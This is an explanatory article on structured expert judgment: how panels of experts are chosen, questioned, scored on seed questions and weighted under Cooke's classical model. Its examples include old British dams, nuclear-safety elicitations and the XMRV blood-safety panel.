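# Structured Expert Judgment Between Intuition and Fixed Rules

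## What structured expert judgment is

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures that fix in advance how organisers draw out, check and combine experts' estimates or evaluations. Engineers, health agencies and company boards use them when they must make a decision, the data are too thin for a formula, and one expert's opinion is too unreliable to act on. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) uses the name only for risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their results on test questions. In its wider sense, the term also covers Delphi panels, whose members answer anonymously over several rounds, and protocols in which a committee scores each dimension of a decision separately before judging the whole.

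Britain's old dams are a good example of why structured expert judgment is needed. Many are earth embankments with a core of compacted wet clay, built without filters or instruments. Water leaking through such a dam can carry soil away and widen the leak, a process called internal erosion. The UK government wanted advice on how often to inspect these dams. That depends on how much time passes between an engineer noticing the trouble and the dam no longer being able to hold back the reservoir. Records don't contain this figure, because owners lower the water when they see a serious leak.

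Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, asked eleven experts how long internal erosion takes to make a dam fail: seven consulting engineers, two owners' representatives and two academics. Their combined best estimate ranged from less than a day for the fastest 2% of dams to about four months for the slowest 2%. Dam owners and engineers who answered a separate questionnaire about real incidents thought the process was far slower, and that 75% of the dams would have held for more than four months without intervention. The government had to make a recommendation even though monthly visits looked ample on the questionnaire's figures and useless for the fastest dams on the panel's.

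### Opinions and rules

One option is to ask a respected engineer and follow his advice. His advice is a holistic judgment, a single overall judgment that he forms in his head from all the information at once. At the other extreme, a mechanical rule is a formula or threshold that turns inputs into a decision with no judgment at the end, such as "empty the reservoir if the leak exceeds so many litres a second". *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* explains that the two differ in how the information is combined, not in the kind of information used. A mechanical rule can include an interviewer's subjective score, and a carefully argued verdict is still holistic if someone weighed the information in their head.

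Researchers have been comparing expert intuition with fixed rules for about a century. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, in which he made forecasts by counting how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in a book, there were about 20 such comparisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136. The rule did clearly better in 64 of them, the two did about equally well in another 64, and the clinicians did better in 8. A clear difference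 was, for example, 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information that went into the rule and more, which gave them an advantage.

The rule has an advantage because it gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, and because many past cases show how much weight each input deserves. Without those cases, it loses that advantage. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) points out that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) contrasts psychiatry, where a model can draw on thousands of patients, with intelligence analysis, where analysts see the Syrian civil war once and may still disagree years later about whether a truce has ended the fighting. The leaking dam is much more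 like the war, because anyone can write a rule for it but nobody can fit that rule to outcomes or test whether it works.

Rare outcomes are hard to predict even where hospitals keep good records. The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later came to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide, classing them as low risk. The algorithms did no better than traditional risk scales. Because those scales are also rules, the finding doesn't show that unaided opinion is better. Clinicians also can't use a rule unless one is available. In the survey *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, about one clinician in ten used a statistical method to reach the final assessment, while 80% relied on their own experience and judgment. A shortage of validated, easy-to-use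 models may be part of the reason.

Structured expert judgment combines intuition with fixed rules. People supply the judgments because no record can, and the organisers set rules for the process. In the classical model, even the last step follows a rule. A formula combines the experts' answers, weighting each expert by their performance on questions with known answers. Those questions provide a small track record, which the question of real interest lacks. Protocols that score each dimension separately instead leave the final step to someone's overall judgment.

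### Estimating and evaluating

Organisers give experts two different jobs. One, which the dam panel had, is to estimate an unknown quantity. Such a quantity has a true value, even if nobody will ever observe it, so an expert can be right or wrong about it. Some unknowns don't suit a panel, and Colson and Cooke repeat examples from earlier work by Cooke and Goossens. The speed of light doesn't need a panel because a laboratory can measure it, and no panel could estimate the behaviour of a god because no science deals with it. The toxicity of a new substance in humans is close to ideal, since it could be measured in theory but not in practice.

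A board deciding whether to buy a competitor must reduce many factors, such as expected savings, hidden liabilities and the fit between the two company cultures, to a yes or a no. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* uses the term "evaluative judgments" for this kind of evaluation and also applies it to product launches and start-up funding. No instrument could measure the merit of the purchase, because it depends partly on what the board cares about. The directors can later see how the purchase turned out, but one result is weak evidence of whether they weighed the factors well.

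The classical model is used for estimation. Experts give numbers with ranges for target questions, which the panel was convened to answer, and for seed questions, whose true answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The organisers need these true answers to score the experts' estimates. Protocols with mediating assessments, which are separate scores on each dimension of a decision, are used for evaluation. The committee scores the dimensions one by one, using the evidence for each, and discusses the decision as a whole only after all the scores are in.

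Delphi panels can estimate quantities, such as dates or failure rates, or score competing proposals. Members answer, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. This works equally well for both tasks, but when members score proposals, their agreement is easy to mistake for correctness.

In practice, decisions often require both estimation and judgment. A board that scores a merger's expected savings relies on someone's estimate of them. A decision about releasing an AI system also requires someone to estimate how likely a given kind of misuse is, and someone to judge whether the system should be released given that risk and the system's benefits.

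### Where the methods come from

Delphi is the oldest of these methods. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s. In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then a young psychologist serving in the Israeli army, changed how it interviewed recruits. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty, and the new scores predicted better. The protocol that MIT Sloan Management Review offers to boards and investment committees uses the same approach.

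Weighted panels began in nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of reactor accidents that included each expert's estimates, so readers could see how much the experts disagreed. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke counts three generations of studies, starting with this one. Outsiders could not follow how the 1975 study's final figures were chosen. Studies in the second generation recorded the experts' reasons and gave every expert equal weight. The third generation, in which Cooke took part, began to measure how well the experts performed. Cooke, then in Delft in the Netherlands, proposed the scoring method with Mendel and Thijs in 1988 and described it in full in a 1991 book.

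Brown and Aspinall instead start the history with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear work is older, but the space industry is also part of the history. Cooke credits Christian Preyssl with starting the first applications at ESTEC, the technical centre of the European Space Agency.

### Putting uncertainty into numbers

Cooke's approach treats an expert's uncertainty as a claim that facts can contradict. The expert therefore has to state it in numbers, usually as a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer gives 2, 20 and 200 days as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a dam's time to failure. The engineer then puts a 5% chance on failure within 2 days, 45% on 2 to 20 days, 45% on 20 to 200 days, and 5% on anything longer. The span from 2 to 200 days is a 90% range.

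Those four chances add up to 100% and form a rough probability distribution, a description of how likely each possible value is. An analyst fills in the shape between the quantiles, assuming as little as possible beyond what the expert said. The analyst can then average the distributions from different experts. If one engineer puts 80% on failure within a month and another puts 20% on it, equal weighting gives a pooled figure of 50%. If the first engineer gets three quarters of the weight based on answers to test questions, the pooled figure is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

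**Overconfidence** means giving ranges that are too narrow. When an expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about one true value should fall outside its range, but an overconfident expert might miss five. Brown and Aspinall thought most of the dam experts made their ranges too narrow, especially for quantities that could vary a thousandfold, and they regard this as a habit of technical experts in every field. In line with this, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and early 2015 were statistically accurate.

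**Statistical accuracy** measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit the true answers. It is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose ranges were sound would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose three of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. If each range really has a 10% chance of missing, and the questions are independent, the chance of no misses is 0.349, of exactly one 0.387 and of exactly two 0.194. These sum to 0.930, which leaves 0.07 for three or more. Colson and Cooke use this case too, and add that the value drops to 0.01 with four misses and 0.002 with five. Because the score falls so steeply, experts' scores can differ enormously.

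The full score also depends on the median. If an expert's ranges caught all ten true values, but every value fell above the median, that one-sided pattern would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

Many writers call this score calibration. Colson and Cooke avoid the word because it suggests that analysts adjust the experts' answers as they would an instrument, which analysts do not do. The score also does not measure how close an expert's best guess came to the truth. Cooke explains in *Building on Foundations* that a panel may answer one question in colonies of bacteria and the next in micrograms of nitrogen per litre, and errors in different units cannot sensibly be added.

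An expert could score well on statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful. **Informativeness** offsets this by measuring how concentrated an expert's ranges are compared with a flat background distribution, which treats every value in the possible span as equally likely. For example, the share of a population exposed to some hazard must lie between 0 and 1, so a flat distribution puts 5% of its probability between 0.05 and 0.10. An expert who puts 90% there is 18 times as concentrated as the background in that interval. An expert whose 90% range runs from 0.03 to 0.90 is barely more concentrated than the background.

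Brown and Aspinall illustrate the two scores with four imaginary experts and two questions, each of which has the true answer 50.

| Expert | 90% ranges | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 90; 15 to 80 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 40 to 60; 45 to 58 | 0.36 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 10 to 45; 15 to 55 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80 to 95; 75 to 85 | 0.007 | 1.60 |

Expert 4 is the most informative of the group but was wrong both times. Experts 1 and 2 have the same statistical accuracy and differ only in informativeness, because expert 2 was far more precise. Two questions are much too few for a real panel, and even expert 4's statistical accuracy score of 0.007 could be due to bad luck.

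Ranges suit quantities, but for events that either happen or do not, forecasters state a single probability. The common measure of these forecasts is the **Brier score**, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 for three events, and only the first and third happen, the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.05. If the third event had not happened, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score about 0.31. That one confident mistake would have made the score worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time, despite two good forecasts.

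Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, writes the score as a mean, while Mellers and colleagues define it as a sum of squared deviations. Some forecasting studies add the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles every score. Before comparing two studies, readers can check what a constant answer of 50% would score in each, which is 0.25 on the single scale and 0.5 on the doubled one.

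## Choosing the questions and the experts

Before experts give any estimates, the organisers decide what to ask, whom to ask and what form the answers should take. This preparation is much the same for a weighted panel, a Delphi panel or a committee that scores dimensions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, 2024), a manual on elicitation, or getting experts to state their judgments. Experts give no judgments until the seventh of the manual's ten steps. NRC staff tried out a draft in three projects on cable fires, operators' errors and leaking valves at nuclear power plants. Many of the problems they met began with the questions or the choice of experts.

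### Asking about something observable

Cooke considers an unknown suitable for expert judgment if someone could measure it in principle but not in practice. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, likewise reserve structured protocols for questions that are "hypothetically verifiable". The test also helps organisers word questions, because if they cannot describe the measurement that would settle a question, each expert will imagine a different one.

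The question "Is a monthly inspection of Britain's old dams enough?" mixes an estimate with an evaluation, because the answer depends partly on how much risk the government will accept. If the government makes that choice, the question for the experts becomes "How quickly does internal erosion make an old dam fail?"

This version leaves the start and end of the period undefined. One engineer may count from the moment water begins to carry soil out of the core, another from the first muddy leak. "Fail" could mean serious damage or a flood. A more precise version is "How many days pass between the first muddy leak an inspector could see and the moment the dam can no longer hold back its reservoir?"

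The question still needs to state its conditions. Owners usually intervene, so an engineer who remembers real incidents will give longer times than one who imagines the reservoir staying full. Dams also differ, and one engineer may picture a typical dam while another pictures the worst. The final wording could be: "Consider all British embankment dams with a clay core and no filters in which a muddy leak becomes visible. If the reservoir stayed full and nobody intervened, what percentage could no longer hold back the water after 30 days?" This could be measured by leaving the leaking dams alone for 30 days and counting the failures, although nobody would do so. The answer is also directly relevant to monthly visits, since these dams could fail between one visit and the next.

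Words such as "effective" and "safe" often stand for an observable event without naming it. For *Viral haemorrhagic septicaemia virus, infectious haematopoietic necrosis virus*, an assessment of the trade in fish eggs, European experts judged how effective various precautions were by estimating how likely a virus was to pass from parent to offspring despite each one.

Good wording reduces misunderstandings but doesn't eliminate them. NRC staff think getting all the experts to understand a question the same way is probably the biggest challenge in elicitation. In the project on operators' errors, they asked the experts how likely a given condition was to lead to a given consequence. Several experts instead estimated how often the condition occurs, because some analysts in their field use one figure as a guide to the other. The organisers explained the difference at the start of the first workshop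 and kept repeating the explanation. One expert still answered the wrong question, so the organisers left out that expert's figures.

In the valve project, the worksheet listed leak sizes and leakage rates in separate columns, and the experts were unsure which column their failure rates should refer to. Some of the leakage rates were wrong, and the team had missed the errors when it tested the sheet. NRC now advises the sponsor's specialists to work through the sheet in a mock session before the panel sees it. Experts in two projects wrote down their assumptions next to their estimates, which made it easier to spot when two people were answering different questions.

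### Splitting a large unknown

Some unknowns are too complex to judge directly. The valve project was about reactor coolant getting past closed valves into pipes that could burst under the pressure. Few engineers can judge how likely that whole sequence is, but a valve specialist can say something about valves and a piping specialist about pipes, so the organisers asked about the parts of the sequence instead.

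The figures in this example are invented. Each part has a best estimate and a 90% range from one third to three times that estimate.

| Part of the sequence | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve leaks badly in a given year | 0.00033 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| The valve behind it leaks too, given the first leak | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A third valve then fails to close | 0.067 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
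| A pipe outside the containment building then bursts | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All four | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying each column. If every estimate is wrong in the same direction by a factor of 3, the result is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width of the 90% range on that scale grows with the square root of the number of parts, so the factor is 3^√4 = 9. The range runs from about 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 22,000.

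Splitting helps here only if a direct estimate of the whole sequence would be less certain than that. If engineers could judge the whole sequence to within a factor of 5, they would do better not to split it. Small errors in the same direction also multiply, so four estimates that are each 1.5 times too high make the result about 5 times too high.

The words "given the first leak" matter even more, because the same wear or the same faulty part may affect both valves, which engineers call a common cause failure. An expert who ignores those words will give the second valve the same probability as the first, 0.001, and the result will drop from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20 million. The experts in the valve project understood "common cause failure" in several ways. The term is so familiar in nuclear risk analysis that nobody noticed the differences until the experts presented their estimates to each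 other, after the training and individual interviews.

Organisers can also split a question too far. If analysts need the constants *a* and *b* in a formula such as *y* = *ab*², NRC advises them to ask experts for the value of *y* under stated conditions and calculate the constants from the answers, because experts have seen *y* and may never have thought about *a*. Experts can also answer only so many questions. The project on operators' errors divided them into 14 types, each with 8 to 25 combinations of circumstances, or between 112 and 350 probabilities in total. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, though other organisers have asked many more and nobody has measured the effect on quality. NRC found that experts tire after three consecutive days.

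A panel that runs out of time may treat the last questions less carefully. The cable-fire panel had to estimate how likely a damaged cable was to set off equipment by mistake and how long this would last. It spent most of its time on the likelihood and then used just two distributions for the duration, one for each type of current. The project's reviewers expected these to understate the uncertainty. It is better to rank the questions beforehand and drop the ones that would hardly change the decision.

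The parts of an unknown can also add up instead of multiplying. In 2017, for *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, 48 US experts estimated what share of the cases caused by each germ came through each route. The organisers had ruled out some routes in advance, which fixed those shares at zero, but they let the experts object and reopened one route, person-to-person spread of *Legionella*.

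### Choosing the panel

Most panels are small. According to Hanea and colleagues, simulations and experiments suggest that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one outlier can shift the result, and beyond 12 each extra person adds very little. The current advice is 4 to 10, plus a few extra in case someone drops out. In its three projects, NRC found that workshops became hard to manage and less effective with more than six or seven people making estimates. Elicitation can also take little time. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, followed the NRC manual with six experts in a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop, although they were collecting practical advice rather than numbers.

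Extra experts add little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all experts are about equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. The average of *n* experts' estimates is then as accurate as the average from *n* / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent experts. Five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to only 1.8. If the correlation is 0.2, five experts are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. Looking for people with different training, employers and data therefore helps more than doubling the size of the panel.

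Variety causes a problem because no one is an expert on everything. The valve project needed people who knew about risk models, valves and pipes. Experts could skip questions outside their field, but they rarely did. At the end they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5, but neither the project team nor the reviewers thought this solved the problem. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, experts could also generally choose which regions and hazards to give estimates for. The valve project suggests that this freedom is not enough and that organisers should assign the questions. NRC mentions that option but has not tried it.

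Organisers also have to check for conflicts of interest. NRC asks each candidate for a written statement and excludes people who work for a company that holds or seeks a licence, or who get substantial support from one, unless nobody else has their knowledge. Under the staff advice it quotes, a professional opinion that no data could change is also a possible conflict. In a small field, these rules might exclude nearly everyone who has worked on the problem. One solution is to let a person with a conflict serve as a resource expert, who presents data and answers questions but gives no estimates. NRC suggests this role for the sponsor's specialists. In the valve project, the sponsor's specialists were supposed to observe, but they joined the discussion and the experts felt under pressure.

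Reputation is a poor way to choose among the remaining candidates. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 experts in fields such as medicine and ecology to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on factual test questions. People largely agreed about who the best experts were, and the correlation between experts' ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85. Yet these rankings were a poor guide to how well the experts did. Hanea and colleagues come to the same conclusion about credentials and recommendations. Besides knowing the subject, an expert on a panel must apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar question and express their doubts in numbers. Organisers can test this with seed questions, which the next section explains.

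NRC still wants leading figures on its panels because it has a different aim, which is to represent the range of views in the technical community. It recommends reminding participants at every session that they are not looking for "the right answer". This is a reasonable aim for a regulator that must defend its decisions. But, as NRC acknowledges, the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. A panel that represents its field perfectly will also share the field's mistakes.

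### Choosing the form of the answers

In the classical model, experts usually give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each unknown. Everyone's range then means the same thing, which makes the answers easy to score and combine. Many experts find these percentages unnatural. In the cable-fire project, some of them ignored the quantiles the organisers had asked for and expressed their uncertainty in their own way. The reviewers recommended flexibility, but organisers can't allow it if they want to score everyone's ranges by the same rule.

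The alternative is to ask four questions: what is the lowest plausible value, what is the highest, what is your best estimate, and how confident are you that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest? The expert chooses the percentage. Suppose an engineer answers 20 days, 100 days, 40 days and 60%. To compare this with other experts' 90% ranges, an analyst can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10 days and the upper limit 40 + 1.5 × 60 = 130 days. This is convenient, but the new range is partly the analyst's work and can include impossible values. If the engineer's lowest value had been 10 days, the new lower limit would have been minus 5 days.

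With either format, it is better to ask for the extremes first. People who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. In a further check described by NRC, the interviewer asks the expert to imagine that the true value is 10% or 15% beyond the stated limit and to explain how that could have happened. If the expert can think of a plausible explanation, the limit should move.

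An expert can give a range for how many of 1,000 valves will leak, because someone could count the leaks. A range around the probability of a single event has no such meaning, since the event either happens or doesn't. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for the range to make experts think harder about their best estimate, but would then use only the best estimate. They admit that researchers haven't tested this idea enough, and asking for the range goes against the guidance for the classical model.

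Very small probabilities confused the NRC panels. One expert in the project on operators' errors said of their own numbers, "I had no idea what they actually meant". The valve panel had to work with rates of about one large leak in 100 million hours, which is easier to think of as one leak about every 11 years among 1,000 valves. In both projects, the experts found such numbers easier to discuss after the organisers gave them examples or practice with rare events.

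### The XMRV panel

A panel can follow all these steps and still answer a question that makes no sense. In October 2009 researchers reported in *Science* that they had found the virus XMRV in 68 of 101 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome. Other researchers had reported it in prostate tumours three years earlier. XMRV is closely related to viruses that cause leukaemia in mice, and if people carried it, they might pass it on by giving blood. Laboratories in Europe and China then tested patients and did not find it. But another team reported related viruses in 6.8% of healthy US blood donors, according to *Absence of Detectable XMRV and Other MLV-Related Viruses in Healthy Blood Donors*.

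Canadian health officials had to decide how to protect blood and organ recipients before scientists had settled the matter. *Xenotropic Murine Leukemia Virus-Related Virus as a Case Study* (Tyshenko, 2012) describes the international panel they brought together in Ottawa on 29 September 2010. The panel included Judy Mikovits and Robert Silverman, who both co-wrote the *Science* paper.

The organisers used Cooke's classical model. Aspinall reports that they tested the experts on 17 seed questions and dropped two questions after a discussion showed that the wording might be ambiguous. The target questions covered how common the virus was, how it spread, how long it stayed hidden, how to reduce the risk and whether it caused disease, but not whether it infected people at all.

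The experts' weighted estimate was that one person in 126 worldwide carried the virus, with a range from five in six to one in 452,300. For the United States, they estimated one adult in 279, with a range from one in 12 to one in 305,500. The group thought these figures were reasonable. It also estimated that 92.7% of carriers had no symptoms and that people typically caught the virus at about age 26. The experts ranked 12 possible routes of infection by comparing them in 66 pairs. They rated red blood cells that had not been filtered to remove white cells as the riskiest, and the blood protein albumin as the safest.

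There were no known carriers. The virus had arisen in a laboratory, when two mouse viruses combined while researchers were growing a human prostate tumour in mice. Infected cells, mouse DNA and other laboratory material had then contaminated samples and test kits. *In-Depth Investigation of Archival and Prospectively Collected Samples* re-examined material from the original prostate study and found no virus in the tissue, only in the stored genetic extracts, which an infected laboratory cell line had contaminated.

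Wilson, Atkinson and Keelan confirm in *The Use of Preliminary Scientific Evidence in Public Health* (2014) that all the initial papers linking the virus to disease were retracted, with or without their authors' agreement. *Science* retracted the chronic fatigue paper in 2011. *Infection of Xenotransplanted Human Cell Lines by Murine Retroviruses* records that the editors of *PLoS Pathogens* retracted the prostate paper in September 2012.

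The panel's US estimate was about a twentieth of the published figure for blood donors. The experts thought it very unlikely that the virus caused disease, and some suggested that the samples might be contaminated, though no published study had yet confirmed this. But they could not express these doubts fully in their estimates, because the organisers had asked for prevalence in the form "1 in ...", which leaves no way to answer "none". Even the widest range therefore excluded zero. Aspinall later listed the case among the problems of elicitation, noting that the facilitator had not fully understood the context.

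The case shows that a tested panel can still answer a question that rests on a false premise. Seed questions test how well experts judge their uncertainty about quantities that someone has measured, so they cannot show that the thing in a target question exists. The organisers have to ask about that separately. They can word a question so that zero is a possible answer, for example: "If a laboratory free of mouse material tested 1,000 randomly chosen adults, in how many would it confirm the virus?" They can also ask for the probability that all the reported infections are due to contamination. Had the panel put this at 60%, its median estimate of prevalence would have been zero, and "one in 279" would have applied only if the virus was real.

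New evidence can also overturn a premise after the panel has finished. NRC therefore asks experts to say how long their judgments will remain valid and what should prompt an update. Such a rule would have helped blood services. In April 2010, before the panel met, Canadian Blood Services and Australia both banned donors with any history of chronic fatigue syndrome. Both bans were still in force when Wilson and colleagues reviewed them after the retractions. Wilson and colleagues recommend that precautionary measures expire on a fixed date unless someone reviews the evidence and renews them.

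## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The classical model weights experts by their results on seed questions, usually about ten or more. The method assumes that experts who judge their uncertainty well on the seed questions will also do so on the target questions. Analysts mostly use a free program called Excalibur, but a spreadsheet is enough to calculate the scores.

### Statistical accuracy

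An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are sound, the expected shares of true answers in these intervals, from the lowest interval to the highest, are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each interval and divides by the number of seed questions, *N*, to get the observed shares *s*. The gap between the two sets of shares is

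*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds nothing. The gap is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*). The chi-square distribution shows how large such gaps become through luck alone. It has three degrees of freedom here because any three of the shares determine the fourth.

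Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions and the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then *I* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444. Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds this with probability 0.83. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges. For B, *I* = 0.751, 2*N* × *I* = 15.0, and the probability is 0.0018.

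The same calculation gives these scores for other results on ten questions:

| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

The first section's simpler calculation, which counted only misses, gave 0.07 for three misses. The full score tests four shares at once, so it takes more misses to lower it.

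Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score of 1 would require half a true answer to fall below the 5% quantile. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score requires at least 20 questions. The expert in the second row still scores 0.55 with ranges that caught every answer, so ten questions can hardly show that someone's ranges are too wide.

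The third row comes from an example by Hanea and Nane. Two experts give identical ranges, but four of the second expert's medians are exactly right. The formula counts a true answer equal to the median as lying below it, so the counts change from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1. The second expert made better guesses but gets less than half the first's score. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't read much into differences between scores above 0.05. However, the weights are proportional to the scores, so the way the formula treats exact matches would leave the second expert with less than half the first's weight.

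With only ten questions, the chi-square curve is also a poor approximation. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, consider it good enough to detect large differences between experts, which most panels have. They propose another score that needs no approximation because it uses the exact point in each expert's distribution where the true value fell. However, an expert whose medians were all too low could do as well on this score as one whose errors went both ways.

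### Informativeness

Informativeness uses the same formula with different inputs. The analyst first sets a background range for each question by taking the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and, for a seed question, the true answer, then extending it at each end by 10% of its length. If these values run from 10 to 90, the background range is 2 to 98. The analyst then calculates the shares of this range, *r*, that the expert's four intervals cover. The expert's informativeness on that question is *I*(*p*, *r*).

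Suppose the background range is 0 to 100 and an expert gives 30, 50 and 70 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The four intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and the informativeness is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.20) = 0.55. If the expert instead gives 40, 50 and 60, which halves the distance between the outer quantiles, the score roughly doubles to 1.15.

The rule doesn't hold for lopsided answers. One of Hanea and Nane's imaginary experts gives 15, 17 and 75. This range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, but both have an informativeness of about 1.15, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

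An expert's informativeness score, unlike statistical accuracy, depends on the rest of the panel. If one expert gives an extreme value, the background range grows and everyone else looks more informative. Analysts therefore can't compare informativeness between panels. If the answers to a question span more than about four powers of ten, analysts usually measure the background on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane admit that this convention comes from experience and has no theoretical basis.

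### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their average informativeness over the seed questions. Suppose expert A's informativeness is 0.8 and expert B's is 1.9. A's product is 0.828 × 0.8 = 0.662 and B's is 0.0018 × 1.9 = 0.0034. A therefore gets 0.662 / (0.662 + 0.0034) = 99.5% of the weight, even though B's ranges are much narrower.

Expert B would need an informativeness of about 370 to earn the same weight as A. The highest score among the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's data was 3.81. According to Colson and Cooke, informativeness usually varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several powers of ten. Cooke chose the two measures partly for this reason. Anyone can give narrower ranges, so if narrowness could make up for misses, overconfident experts would get the most weight. In practice,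 informativeness affects the weights mainly when experts have similar accuracy.

Experts also get no weight if their statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn. The lowest score keeps everyone, the next drops the least accurate expert, and so on until only the most accurate expert remains. For each cut-off, the analyst pools the remaining experts' distributions and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the pool with the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. With A and B, the analyst compares only two pools, the 99.5% mix and A alone.

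This method often gives weight to very few experts. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine who estimated the damage done by invasive species in the US Great Lakes. Their statistical accuracy ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two kept any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best choice of cut-off gave all the weight to one person. Sometimes nobody else had done well, but more often adding others would only have diluted the best expert's answers.

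Experts with no weight still affect the result because their quantiles help set the background ranges. In a study of melting ice sheets, only two experts had any weight. When the analysts removed one of the unweighted experts, the pool's statistical accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Hanea and Nane take this as proof that unweighted experts are valuable, but it also means that the result can depend on someone whose judgments were given no weight.

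The idea of optimising the cut-off came from Simon French. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) explains that his theory required a cut-off above zero but didn't determine how high. Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke thinks this doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

Optimising doesn't always find the best pool either. In a defence study with 13 seed questions, three experts tied for the highest possible accuracy. Any cut-off that kept one of them kept all three, and together they did worse than each did alone. The pool matched the best experts only after the analysts removed one particular member of the three.

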